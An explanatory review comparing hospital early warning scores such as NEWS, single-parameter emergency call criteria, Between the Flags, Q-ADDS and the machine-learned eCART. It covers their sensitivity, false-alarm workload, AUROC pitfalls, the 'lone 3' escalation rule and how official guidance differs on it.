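The records cover 103,998 stays between May 2011 and December 2013 at a general hospital with about 1,000 beds. Nurses entered vital signs at the bedside on hand-held devices. The researchers discarded incomplete sets of vital signs and left out intensive care and patients who went home on the day they arrived. For each remaining set, they checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or was unexpectedly moved to intensive care in the next 24 hours.

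Two rules are easiest to compare at equal specificity, because they then raise about the same number of false alarms. One of the lists, from Bell and colleagues' work at a Scandinavian university hospital, has almost the same specificity as NEWS with the trigger set at 6. It triggers on a pulse under 40 or over 130, a breathing rate under 8 or over 30, a systolic pressure under 90, a saturation under 90% on oxygen, or reduced consciousness. The counts below apply the published percentages to the 20,705 sets that preceded a bad outcome and the 2,225,073 that did not.

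| | Bell's standard list | NEWS of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Sets before a bad outcome, caught | 8,800 | 11,600 |
| Sets before a bad outcome, missed | 11,900 | 9,100 |
| False alarms | 104,600 | 106,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| Trigger rate | 5.0% | 5.3% |

NEWS correctly flags about 2,800 more observation sets than the single-parameter criteria, but it also raises about 2,200 more false alarms. (Because the published percentages are rounded, the number of extra false alarms could be anywhere from zero to about 4,400.) About nine in ten triggers are false alarms under either rule. NEWS triggers roughly 125 times a day, which is more than any emergency team could answer, although many of the triggers are repeats for the same patient. At the official emergency threshold of 7, the figure drops to about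 70 a day.

Bell's group also had a stricter and a wider version of its list, which show the effect of moving the limits. The strict version lowers the systolic limit to 80. Its specificity is 97.4%, the same as that of NEWS at 7, but it catches 32.7% of the sets before a bad outcome, compared with 44.5% for NEWS. The wide version raises the systolic limit to 100 and triggers on any pulse under 50 or over 120. It catches 55.7% of the sets before a bad outcome, about as many as NEWS at 6, but it also triggers on 13.0% of the sets that no bad outcome followed, nearly three times the 4.8% for NEWS.

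A stronger list than Bell's among the 44 is a variant by Cretikos and colleagues, who had experimented with the limits of another list. It has a sensitivity of 46.1% and a specificity of 95.4%. NEWS with the trigger at 6 is 10 percentage points more sensitive than this variant, compared with 14 points more than Bell's list. The loosest lists do worst. An "early" list by Harrison and colleagues has a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 71.5%, while NEWS with the trigger at 3 has a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 73.8%.

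NEWS also leads on each outcome taken separately. The specificities behind these figures differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Outcome within 24 hours | Sensitivity of Bell's standard list | Sensitivity of NEWS of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 49.9% | 65.4% |
| Unexpected intensive care admission | 38.0% | 49.9% |
| Cardiac arrest | 21.5% | 31.5% |

Neither rule predicts cardiac arrest well. More than two-thirds of the observations in the day before an arrest would not have reached a NEWS threshold of 6, and the single-parameter criteria would have missed more. The results for death probably overstate how well the rules perform, because the data include patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. Many of these patients' deaths were expected, and an emergency call might have been unwelcome.

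One of the paper's arguments against lists doesn't work, because it also applies to NEWS. Smith and colleagues point out that all the variants Cretikos's group tested had positive predictive values below 16%, but the value for NEWS in Portsmouth, at a threshold of 7, works out at about 14%.

### Why AUROC overstates the gap

Smith and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.88 for NEWS and none for the single-parameter lists. Other researchers do calculate one for single-parameter systems, but it is easy to misread. The curve for a rule with a single cut-off is two straight lines that meet at one point, and the area under them is the average of the rule's sensitivity and specificity. The table gives this average for several rules in the Portsmouth data.

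| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, every threshold | – | – | 0.88 |
| NEWS, cut only at 4 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 0.81 |
| NEWS, cut only at 6 | 56.0% | 95.2% | 0.76 |
| NEWS, cut only at 7 | 44.5% | 97.4% | 0.71 |
| Harrison's early list | 71.2% | 71.5% | 0.71 |
| Bell's standard list | 42.4% | 95.3% | 0.69 |
| Bell's strict list | 32.7% | 97.4% | 0.65 |

NEWS drops from 0.88 to 0.71 when it has a single cut-off at 7, with the same points and patients. Of the 0.23 gap between NEWS at 0.88 and Bell's strict list at 0.65, 0.17 comes from the number of cut-offs and only 0.06 from better detection at the same specificity. The single-cut figure is also a poor guide to workload. Harrison's early list ties with NEWS at 7, but it fires on about 29% of observations, compared with 3% for NEWS at 7.

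The loss comes from ties. A list gives patient A the same result as someone with perfect readings, and AUROC counts each such tie as half a success. Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the rule. If staff use it to decide who needs hourly observations and who can wait until the evening, its inability to rank patients below the trigger is a real weakness. If they use it only to decide whether to call the emergency team, that ranking is irrelevant, and the two designs should be compared at the trigger.

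### The American result

The five-hospital comparison, published in 2018, used the records of all patients admitted between November 2008 and August 2013. It counted cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care and death within 24 hours as adverse events. NEWS had a higher AUROC than Between the Flags (0.718 against 0.663), but it found no more adverse events when the researchers matched the two systems on specificity. The red zone of Between the Flags had a specificity of 95.0%, which corresponded to a NEWS of 5 or more, and the yellow zone had a specificity of 27.5%, which corresponded to a NEWS of 2 or more.

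Both findings can be true. Most of the plot lies between the two zones, where the Between the Flags curve is only a straight line joining its two points. NEWS has further thresholds there, at 3 and 4, so its curve can rise above that line even if it is no higher at either end. The extra area is useful to a hospital that would act on a total of 3 or 4, but not to one that has already settled on the red zone's workload.

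This still leaves a conflict with the Portsmouth results, where NEWS was well ahead at a specificity of 95%. Imprecise matching could explain part of the conflict. NEWS thresholds are whole numbers, and in the Portsmouth data, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 increases specificity by 3.8 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 10.8. A mismatch of half a step could hide a lead of several percentage points, although it would have to occur at both zones.

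The outcomes also differ. Deaths account for 52% of the Portsmouth observations that preceded a bad outcome, while the outcomes in American studies of this kind are mostly transfers to intensive care. Portsmouth counted only unexpected admissions, but American records often don't show whether a transfer was planned, and hospitals vary in whom they send to intensive care. This probably explains why every score looks worse in the American data, but not why NEWS's lead disappeared there, because in Portsmouth NEWS beat Bell's list by 12 percentage points on intensive care admissions alone.

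Missing oxygen data are a better candidate explanation. *Predicting clinical deterioration with Q-ADDS compared to NEWS, Between the Flags* (Campbell, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the sites in the earlier study reliably recorded oxygen delivery. In Portsmouth, patients were receiving supplemental oxygen in 18.7% of the observations. NEWS adds 2 points for supplemental oxygen, so a patient with a true total of 7 appears to have a 5 if the record omits it. Between the Flags doesn't use this item, so the missing data would weaken only NEWS.

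### Four tools at one Chicago hospital

For that reason, Campbell and colleagues used records from one hospital, the University of Chicago's. The records contained 5,349,995 sets of vital signs from 224,912 admissions between 2008 and 2018, and 5.2% of the admissions ended in death on the ward or direct transfer from the ward to intensive care. The study compared NEWS and Between the Flags with Q-ADDS, a combination system from Queensland, and eCART, a computed score that also uses laboratory results and patient details. These figures are from the paper's tables and main text; its abstract gives slightly different AUROCs.

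| Tool | AUROC | Emergency trigger | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.79 | 97 or more | 29% | 97% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| NEWS | 0.73 | 7 or more | 24% | 97% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Q-ADDS | 0.72 | 8 or more, or one extreme value | 14% | 99% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Between the Flags | 0.64 | red zone | 19% | 96% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

At the emergency trigger, NEWS has higher sensitivity and specificity than the red zone. It fires about 30,000 fewer times over the ten years and catches roughly 3,300 more of the observations that preceded a bad outcome. The typical warning time is 36 hours for both. The score's advantage therefore reappears when oxygen is recorded, although its lead of 5 percentage points in sensitivity is modest compared with 12 in Portsmouth at a similar setting. This isn't a clean test of the oxygen explanation,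 because the study also covered more years and fewer hospitals than the earlier one and used a slightly different outcome.

The AUROCs in the table again overstate the difference. Between the Flags has two cut-offs, and joining its two ROC points with straight lines gives an area of 0.64, the published figure. The same calculation for NEWS, using only its official cut-offs at 5 and 7, would give about 0.67 rather than 0.73. Two-thirds of the gap between the two systems therefore comes from NEWS having more thresholds.

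Q-ADDS has the highest predictive value and the lowest sensitivity because its emergency trigger is the strictest. Its next level down, a total of 6 or more, has a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 96%, very close to NEWS at 7. The two systems are about equally accurate and differ mainly in who responds. Under Q-ADDS, a senior ward doctor goes to many of the patients who would get a critical care team under NEWS.

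The false-alarm problem is worst in the yellow zone, the lower tier of Between the Flags. At least one vital sign was in the yellow zone in 44% of all observations, and 91% of admissions reached it at some point. NEWS reached 5, its first urgent threshold, in 12% of observations. The yellow zone does catch more than a NEWS of 5 (66% against 44%), but no ward could send a doctor for almost half of its observations. New South Wales avoids this by having nurses decide which of these patients need a doctor, and a comparison of written rules can't measure how well they do it.

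### Did NEWS have a home advantage?

Prytherch and colleagues built ViEWS, the forerunner of NEWS, in Portsmouth, and prediction rules usually do best on patients like those whose data were used to build them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their later data include surgical patients and whole hospital stays, while the original work covered only acute medical patients while they were on the assessment unit.

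Results from other hospitals suggest that the advantage is small. If the weights fitted only Portsmouth's patients, NEWS should be worse at predicting death elsewhere, but its AUROC for death is only slightly lower in Chicago (0.88) than in Portsmouth (0.91). Its AUROC for intensive care admission falls further, from 0.86 to 0.72. Because the fall is mostly in one outcome, it suggests differences in how hospitals use intensive care more than badly fitting weights.

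The largest comparison is *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which analysed 1,487,263 stays at 22 hospitals in California and 6 in Illinois, using the highest score each patient reached before the outcome. For death in hospital, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.87 in California and 0.86 in Illinois, while Between the Flags had 0.73 and 0.74. These figures have the usual problem, but Liu and colleagues also plotted the share of patients each system would flag against the share of deaths it would catch. NEWS flagged the fewest patients at every level of sensitivity.

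The unit of counting strongly affected their results. A NEWS of 6 or more at any time in the stay caught 87–89% of deaths, far above the 65% in Portsmouth, because a patient who stays for days has many chances to reach 6. For the same reason, it flagged 36–37% of all patients. Performance also depended on the outcome being predicted. Among patients without a suspected infection, the AUROC of NEWS for intensive care transfer or death was only 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois.

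These results suggest that a score like NEWS is probably 5 to 14 percentage points more sensitive than single-parameter criteria for the same number of false alarms. That advantage can disappear, as it did in the five-hospital study, perhaps because the records lacked one of the items in the score.

### Older and smaller comparisons

*Risk stratification of hospitalized patients on the wards* (2013), a review by Churpek, Yuen and Edelson, reported the same ranking earlier. In a database of more than 59,000 ward admissions, single-parameter systems such as the criteria from the MERIT trial of emergency teams were the least accurate, and aggregate scores were the most accurate. Three aggregate scores, including ViEWS, tied at an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting death. Because the ranking is based on AUROC, it gives little indication of how the MERIT criteria would compare with a score at the same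 number of calls.

*Medical emergency team activation* (Tirkkonen, Olkkola and colleagues, 2014), a Finnish study, avoids that problem by treating both designs as on-off rules. On two separate days, staff at a university hospital measured the vital signs of every adult ward patient who had no treatment limits, 615 people in all. Measuring everyone also removes a bias in routine records, where nurses measure the patients they are worried about more often. The researchers calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad outcome in patients who met a rule with the odds in those who didn't, and adjusted them for age, other illnesses and similar factors.

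| Outcome | Hospital's single-parameter criteria | NEWS of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event in hospital | 1.87 (0.55–6.30) | 7.45 (2.39–23.3) |
| Death within 30 days | 2.13 (0.79–5.72) | 11.4 (4.40–29.6) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Tirkkonen and colleagues conclude that the conventional criteria "were not able to detect high risk patients", which is too strong a claim for a study of 615 patients. The study favours NEWS, but it can't establish by how much. The conventional criteria's interval for death is compatible with both no predictive value and a nearly sixfold rise in the odds, and it overlaps with the interval for NEWS. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how many patients a rule flagged, and a stricter rule will often have a higher odds ratio.

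Single-parameter systems differ so much that comparing an aggregate score with any one of them can mislead. In *A review, and performance evaluation, of single-parameter "track and trigger" systems*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2008) found 39 systems and tested 30 of them on the admission vital signs of 9,987 patients. Sensitivity for death at any point in the stay ranged from 7.3% to 52.8%, and specificity from 69.1% to 98.1%. The strictest system would have triggered 234 calls and the loosest 3,271, equal to a third of all admissions.

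The predictive values in that study, 13.5% to 26.1%, are much higher than those in the later Portsmouth work because bad outcomes were more common, not because the lists were better. About 8% of the 2008 patients died, judging by the published figures, while only 0.9% of the later observations preceded a bad outcome. A death that may be weeks away is also hard for any rule to predict from one set of readings taken at admission, so the low sensitivities are not evidence against lists in particular.

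Gao, McDonnell and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Systematic review and evaluation of physiological track and trigger warning systems* that the data were insufficient to identify the best system. They examined 25 systems of both designs and collected data from 31 hospitals in England and Wales, but only 15 datasets were good enough to use. The median sensitivity was 43.3% and the median positive predictive value was 36.7%. Their outcome included admission to critical care and decisions not to attempt resuscitation, both of which often follow from a call. A rule that brings a senior doctor to the bedside can therefore produce the outcome it is supposed to predict, which may be one reason for the high predictive value.

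### Scores computed from the whole record

NEWS dates from a time when nurses added up points on paper. A hospital with electronic records can instead have a computer estimate each patient's risk from the full record, and the best of these scores are now clearly more accurate than NEWS. The current version of eCART uses 97 variables, including laboratory results, age, nursing assessments and recent trends. Its method, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike a simple sum of points, it can learn, for instance, that a fast pulse means something different when the blood pressure is also falling.

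Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained eCART on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and tested it on 1,769,461 admissions at 21 hospitals elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. At the emergency thresholds, eCART flagged 38.6% of the observations that preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care, with a positive predictive value of 14.2%. NEWS, at a threshold of 7, flagged 28.0%, with a positive predictive value of 9.9%. eCART's AUROC was similar, at 0.828, in a further 205,946 admissions for which the system calculated the score live.

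Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores in 362,926 stays on seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. Two were commercial, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from a leading supplier of hospital record software. Another, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), is an older and simpler relative of NEWS. The researchers chose the threshold for each score whose specificity was closest to that of NEWS at a threshold of 7.

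| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 42.5% | 98.4% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 30.5% | 98.2% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.5% | 98.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 24.2% | 98.4% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 27.6% | 98.5% | 16.9% |

The workload benefit is larger than it appears from these figures. When the researchers instead matched the scores to the sensitivity of NEWS at 5, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. NEWS2, the version British hospitals use now, is about as accurate as NEWS, so findings about NEWS should mostly apply to it.

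More complex models did not always perform better. NEWS, which uses seven vital-sign items on a paper chart, did at least as well as the Rothman Index and better than the Epic index. In Churpek and colleagues' data, an older version of eCART based on logistic regression beat NEWS overall but lost to it in one of the three health systems, 0.754 to 0.808. In the largest system, the older eCART did slightly better than the new one. A complex model depends on what each hospital records, so it can lose accuracy at a hospital that records data differently.

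These two papers didn't test a single-parameter list, but the earlier five-hospital study compared one, Between the Flags, with the eCART of that time. At the same specificity, eCART caught 13 more adverse events per 10,000 patients than the list's red zone and 22 more than its yellow zone. So a combined score could beat the list in that study, although NEWS couldn't. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining parameters, because eCART also used more information. Campbell and colleagues think this extra information is the main reason for eCART's lead, since changing the thresholds in Q-ADDS left the AUROC at 0.72.

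Two of the most heavily weighted variables in the current eCART are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours. A single bad reading can therefore affect the score substantially, but the model combines it with the other variables instead of triggering a call on that reading alone.

### Who made the comparisons

Most of this evidence comes from two groups, and each has a stake in an early warning score. The Portsmouth hospital received royalties on VitalPAC, the software that recorded its patients' vital signs, and three members of Smith's group worked for the hospital. Smith also sat on the committee that developed NEWS. However, the group's paper gives the limits used in each list and each list's sensitivity and specificity, so a sceptical reader can redo the comparison.

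The Chicago group's competing interest is in eCART. Edelson and Churpek declared a pending patent on risk algorithms, and Edelson part-owned a company developing such products. AgileMD, which obtained clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration to market eCART, is among the author affiliations in both recent papers. The two papers probably share some patients, because the 2025 validation included hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and Yale's ethics board was among those that approved it. An evaluation of eCART by an unconnected team would be more useful than another large one from this group. The group is fairly impartial between lists and scores, though, because Between the Flags and NEWS both compete with eCART and it has nothing to gain from ranking one above the other.

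The quality of the research is a more general worry. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested such scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. The rating tool is strict, and an article counts as low-risk only if it passes in all four areas: choice of patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. A high-risk rating means the result could be wrong, but doesn't show in which direction. The review covered only scores, so it gives no reason to think the evidence for single-parameter lists is any sounder.

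Gerry and colleagues found that researchers often discarded observations with missing items, which hides the advantage a list of single-parameter criteria has when readings are incomplete. The Portsmouth comparison has this bias because it used only complete sets. Liu and colleagues instead filled initial gaps with normal values, and NEWS still performed better, so discarding incomplete sets can't be the whole reason for its lead.

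The other fault concerns calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, which matters to any hospital that sets its trigger by weighing missed cases against unnecessary calls. Only 13 of the 84 articles that tested a score on new patients checked it. Churpek and colleagues did, and found that eCART's predictions matched the observed rates closely at low scores but were too low at high ones. A hospital whose cut-off fell in that upper range would therefore call for help too rarely.

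## What one extreme value and the weights add to the total

Under NEWS, a score of 3 on any one sign prompts a review, however low the total. This rule allows a cleaner test than comparing lists of single-parameter criteria with aggregate scores, because researchers can keep the same patients, measurements and points, add the rule, and count what changes. They can also replace the points with a simple count of abnormal signs.

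### A rule from a committee

The original rule, in the Royal College of Physicians' *Outline clinical response to NEWS triggers* (2012), puts one extreme value ("3 in one parameter") at the same level as a total of 5 or more. The data behind the score didn't support this. The designers of ViEWS, from which NEWS comes, chose the points so that the total would predict death within 24 hours. They didn't intend a 3 on one vital sign to mean more than a 2 and a 1, or three 1s.

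The committee that turned ViEWS into NEWS added the single-sign rule by consensus. According to the Royal College of Physicians (2017), members worried that staff might ignore an extreme reading because the total was too low to trigger a response, though they thought this would be very unusual.

A score of 3 on a single sign with a total of only 3 or 4 turned out to be common. Jarvis and colleagues found it in 36,207 of 942,887 complete sets of observations, or one in 26, from 45,678 stays at the Portsmouth hospital in 2010 and 2011. The 2017 report nevertheless repeats that a lone 3 is "very unusual", and also cites evidence that acting on it would raise workload by 40%.

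### What a single 3 is worth

The Portsmouth data suit this question because the hospital did not require staff to escalate for a lone 3 at the time, only for a total of 6 or more. Jarvis and colleagues picked one set of observations at random from each stay, so that long stays would not dominate, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The table gives the odds of death, cardiac arrest or unexpected intensive care admission within 24 hours, relative to the odds at a total of 5.

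| Total | Made up of | Relative odds (95% interval) | Doctor called under the 2012 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | any combination | 1.00 (0.79–1.22) | yes |
| 4 | a 3 and a 1 | 0.54 (0.32–0.79) | yes |
| 4 | no sign scoring 3 | 0.41 (0.27–0.55) | no |
| 3 | one sign scoring 3 | 0.25 (0.14–0.37) | yes |
| 3 | no sign scoring 3 | 0.20 (0.14–0.27) | no |

The total matters far more than how the points are spread across the signs. Each extra point roughly doubles the risk, so a total of 5 carries about four times the risk of a total of 3 from one sign, yet the 2012 rule required the same response to both. The rule also required calling a doctor for patients whose only points were a 3 on one sign, but not for patients with a total of 4 spread over several signs. The second group had higher odds (0.41 against 0.25), although that difference could be due to chance.

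We can use these outcome data to compare the two hypothetical patients. Patient B, whose only abnormality is a systolic pressure of 85, belongs in the row for one sign scoring 3. Patient A, with five mild abnormalities, has a total of 6, one point above the top of the table. If the doubling continues for another point, the odds of a bad outcome are about eight times as high for patients like A as for patients like B.

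At the same total score, one extreme sign may be slightly more dangerous than several mild ones. In the table, patients with one extreme sign had 1.25 times the odds of patients whose points were spread out at a total of 3, and 1.3 times the odds at a total of 4, but neither difference is statistically significant. If these differences are real and each point doubles the risk, concentrating the points in one sign is equivalent to adding about a third of a point. Patient A is in more danger because five mild abnormalities add up to more points than NEWS allows for any single one.

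When the researchers looked at each sign separately, only a temperature of 35.0 °C or less carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. They compared six signs across several outcomes, so one such result could easily be due to chance. Low temperatures were also rare. Reduced consciousness was a much more common reason for a single score of 3 and may be a more useful warning, but its risk was not significantly higher than that of a total of 5.

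### A thousand calls for one more patient

To measure the burden of the rule, Jarvis and colleagues applied it to every observation in the hospital and counted the patients it would have flagged in the 24 hours before a bad outcome. The last row and last column of this table follow from their figures.

| | Total of 5 or more | With any single 3 added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations per day | 220 | 307 | 87 |
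| Patients flagged before a bad outcome, per day | 2.99 (93.6%) | 3.08 (96.3%) | 0.09 |
| Escalations per patient flagged | 74 | 100 | about 970 |

The average hides most of the cost. With the rule added, the hospital makes 100 escalations per patient flagged instead of 74, which sounds tolerable. But the 87 *extra* escalations find only 0.09 of a patient, so each additional patient costs nearly 1,000 escalations, about 13 times the usual price. If a review takes a doctor 15 minutes, that is some 240 hours of work to flag one more patient, who may or may not benefit. (The 36,207 sets with a lone 3, spread over the 488 days of the study, come to 74 a day and not 87. Using that lower number would bring the cost down to about 820.)

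The rule finds few extra patients because the total had already flagged almost everybody. Patients who are about to die or go to intensive care tend to have several sets of observations in their last 24 hours, and 93.6% of them reached a total of 5 on at least one. The rule can only help with the other 6.4%, where it does fairly well, finding about two in five. For cardiac arrest, which the total predicts less well, the rule raises the share of patients flagged from 87.3% to 92.4%. A hospital that considers any missed arrest unacceptable might still want the rule.

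The results are similar with one random observation set per stay. Adding the single-sign rule to a threshold of 5 or more raises the trigger rate from 7.5% to 11.3% and sensitivity from 70.5% to 75.2%. Dividing sensitivity by trigger rate shows that a set with a total of 5 or more is 9.4 times as likely as the average set to precede a bad outcome. A set that triggers only the single-sign rule is 1.2 times as likely (4.7 divided by 3.8). A patient with a lone 3 is therefore at greater risk than the typical healthy-looking patient, but at barely more risk than the ward average, which a few very ill patients raise.

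Campbell and colleagues found closely matching results in Chicago records, which matters because some of the Portsmouth researchers or their wives held shares in the company that developed VitalPAC with the hospital. In Chicago, the rule raised the sensitivity of NEWS at its lower threshold from 44% to 49% and cut specificity from 88% to 84%. Alerts rose from 12% to 16% of observation sets, an increase of 38% in the unrounded counts. The share of admissions with at least one alert rose from 44% to 58%. The observation sets that the rule added were about 1.1 times as likely as an average set to precede a bad outcome. Because the published sensitivities are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3, well below the 3.6 for a total of 5 or more.

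A hospital that wants higher sensitivity can also lower the trigger on the total score. In Smith and colleagues' later Portsmouth data, lowering it from 5 to 4 raises sensitivity by 9.3 percentage points and false alarms by 6.3 points. That is about 1.5 points of sensitivity for each extra point of false alarms, compared with 1.2 for the single-sign rule. The difference is uncertain because the two figures come from different years and were counted differently, but the single-sign rule has no obvious advantage over lowering the trigger.

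### Why the finding doesn't condemn single triggers

The study tests a single trigger only at the level that scores 3 under NEWS, which is milder than the threshold on a typical MET list. A breathing rate of 25 scores 3, but the MET list triggers only above 30. A pulse of 131 also scores 3, but the list triggers only above 140. Readings just past the NEWS limits are presumably much more common than readings far beyond them, so they would dominate the average.

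Jarvis and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that a very abnormal value can mean imminent death and that it would be wrong not to escalate. But they argue that NEWS gives 3 points to values that aren't extreme enough for a lone 3 to mean that. They suggest setting a separate, more extreme limit for each sign, perhaps where the risk equals that of a total of 5, which is four times the risk of a lone 3. They also suggest keeping the hourly observations after a lone 3 but dropping the automatic call to a doctor.

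Treatment may also have made lone 3s look safer than they are. The hospital encouraged staff to call for help whenever they were worried, and a nurse is more likely to worry about one alarming number than about several slightly odd ones. A single failing organ is also easier to recognise and treat than a general decline. If patients with a lone 3 got help sooner, fewer of them would have had bad outcomes. The researchers had no record of treatment, so they couldn't estimate the size of this effect, but it would have to be very large to account for a fourfold gap in risk.

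The workload figures may not apply exactly to NEWS2. New confusion now scores 3, so the rule covers a group of patients the study did not include. The second oxygen scale reduces the number of patients who meet the rule. Someone with chronic lung disease whose usual saturation is 90% scored 3 at every set of observations under the original score, but scores 0 on the new scale.

### Official bodies disagree about a lone 3

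The Royal College of Physicians changed the rule in 2017 because of the Portsmouth results. A score of 3 on a single parameter no longer counts the same as a total of 5, and its *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) places such a score in a new "low–medium" risk band. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse who records a single 3 must still observe the patient at least every hour and inform the medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate. At a total of 5, the nurse must inform the team immediately and request an urgent assessment. The change therefore leaves the nurse's observation workload as it was, but gives the doctor some more time and more freedom to decide that nothing further is needed.

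NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, is stricter about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Evaluating risk*, part of its guideline for people aged 16 or over, calls for a high-priority review when a single parameter scores 3. The reviewer must be a clinician competent in acute illness, at least at the level of a second-year doctor, and must reach a definite decision on the patient's level of risk.

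In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee describes a score of 3 on a single parameter as an important red flag for organ failure. It reached this view from clinical experience, "despite the lack of evidence". It also notes that the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, whose 2022 statement on sepsis supplied the risk bands, does not support systematically escalating care on a single 3. The Academy wants such readings to prompt closer observation and investigation.

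NICE also uses a single extreme value to help set the risk level of a patient whose total has already triggered a response. A patient with suspected sepsis and a total of 5 or 6 is normally at moderate risk, and doctors can take up to three hours to look for the cause before giving antibiotics. If one sign accounts for 3 of those points, a clinician has to judge why. The patient moves up to high risk and should have antibiotics within an hour if the infection is the likely reason, but stays at moderate risk if the reason is something else, such as a long-standing condition. NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a draft update from June, keeps this wording and reopens only the evidence on one blood test.

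The US Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, goes furthest in discounting a single extreme value. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its instructions for NEWS, under which a 3 on one sign should neither prompt intervention by itself nor increase the frequency of observations when the total is 4 or less. Gazmuri's own hospital belongs to the veterans' system but calls its emergency team on single signs instead.

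| Body | Response to a lone 3 when the total is below 5 |
|---|---|
| Royal College of Physicians, 2012 | same as for a total of 5 or more |
| Royal College of Physicians, 2017 | hourly observations; ward doctors review and decide |
| NICE, suspected sepsis | high-priority review to settle the level of risk |
| Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, sepsis | closer observation and investigation, no automatic escalation |
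| Veterans Health Administration, as given by Gazmuri and colleagues | no intervention or extra observations for that reason alone |

For ordinary ward patients, the evidence supports something close to the Royal College's current position, or even Jarvis and colleagues' version without the automatic review. The veterans' rule seems too relaxed. It treats a systolic pressure of 60 the same as one of 90, and unlike the other rules it doesn't require another check within the hour. It also depends heavily on nurses measuring the total on time. The VA OIG inspected the veterans' hospital in Los Angeles after a patient's death, and its *Review of Response to Changes in a Patient's Condition and Quality Reviews* (2025) found that nurses had not taken NEWS as often as required and had not acted on raised scores.

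NICE may still be right about sepsis. The Portsmouth and Chicago figures are averages over all patients, including people whose blood pressure is always low or who are recovering normally from an operation. Among patients with an infection, a sudden drop in blood pressure or new confusion could well be a stronger warning sign, though nobody on the committee claimed to have data showing that it is.

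### Counting abnormal signs without weighting them

If an extreme value adds so little to the total, the weights may be unnecessary. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested this in *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning*, using 36 published scores and 1,564,153 sets of observations from 68,576 Portsmouth stays. They converted every score to a binary version by giving 1 point to any sign that would have scored above 0. The total is then the number of abnormal signs. Binary NEWS runs from 0 to 7, and a trigger of 3 is reached when at least three of the seven signs are abnormal.

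Most of the scores got worse, though often not by much. Binary NEWS had a higher AUROC than the full version of every other score in the study, and only full NEWS had a higher AUROC than binary NEWS. The boundary between normal and abnormal therefore seems to matter more than the points given beyond it. An earlier computer analysis set the boundaries so that a reading scores 0 if its risk is below the average for all patients and at least 1 if the risk is above average, and its results supported the boundaries NEWS uses.

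The weights still do some work, as the triggers show:

| | NEWS of 5 or more | Binary NEWS of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| *All observations* | | |
| Sets that trigger | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| Stays with at least one trigger | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Patients triggering per day | 118 | 145 |
| Bad outcomes with a trigger in the 24 hours before | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| *One random set per stay* | | |
| Sensitivity | 69.7% | 67.7% |
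| Specificity | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 11.8% | 9.6% |

Binary NEWS, which counts abnormal vital signs instead of weighting them, produces 15% more triggers and sends staff to 27 more patients a day. The share of bad outcomes with a warning rises by half a percentage point, which could be chance. On single observations, Binary NEWS has slightly lower sensitivity and specificity, and it produces about 9.4 false alarms for every true one instead of 7.5.

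The two versions disagree on some patients. Someone with a saturation of 95%, a pulse of 92 and a temperature of 38.1 °C has three abnormal signs and triggers the binary score, though this could be a person with a heavy cold. The same readings score 3 points on full NEWS, and a nurse decides what to do. A patient on oxygen with a saturation of only 88% has two abnormal items, which don't trigger the binary score but add up to 5 points on full NEWS. Patient A triggers both versions easily. Patient B triggers neither, and the binary score would count a blood pressure of 60 the same as one of 105. Missing the patient on oxygen is a serious fault in the binary score, even if such cases are too few to lower its average performance.

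Dawes's work on equal weights suggests that ignoring differences in importance between signs should cause only a small loss like this, but the binary score also discards how abnormal each reading is. The loss is still small, which suggests that severely ill patients on ordinary wards usually have several abnormal signs at once, so the count rises with severity. This would also explain why the single-3 rule finds so few new patients.

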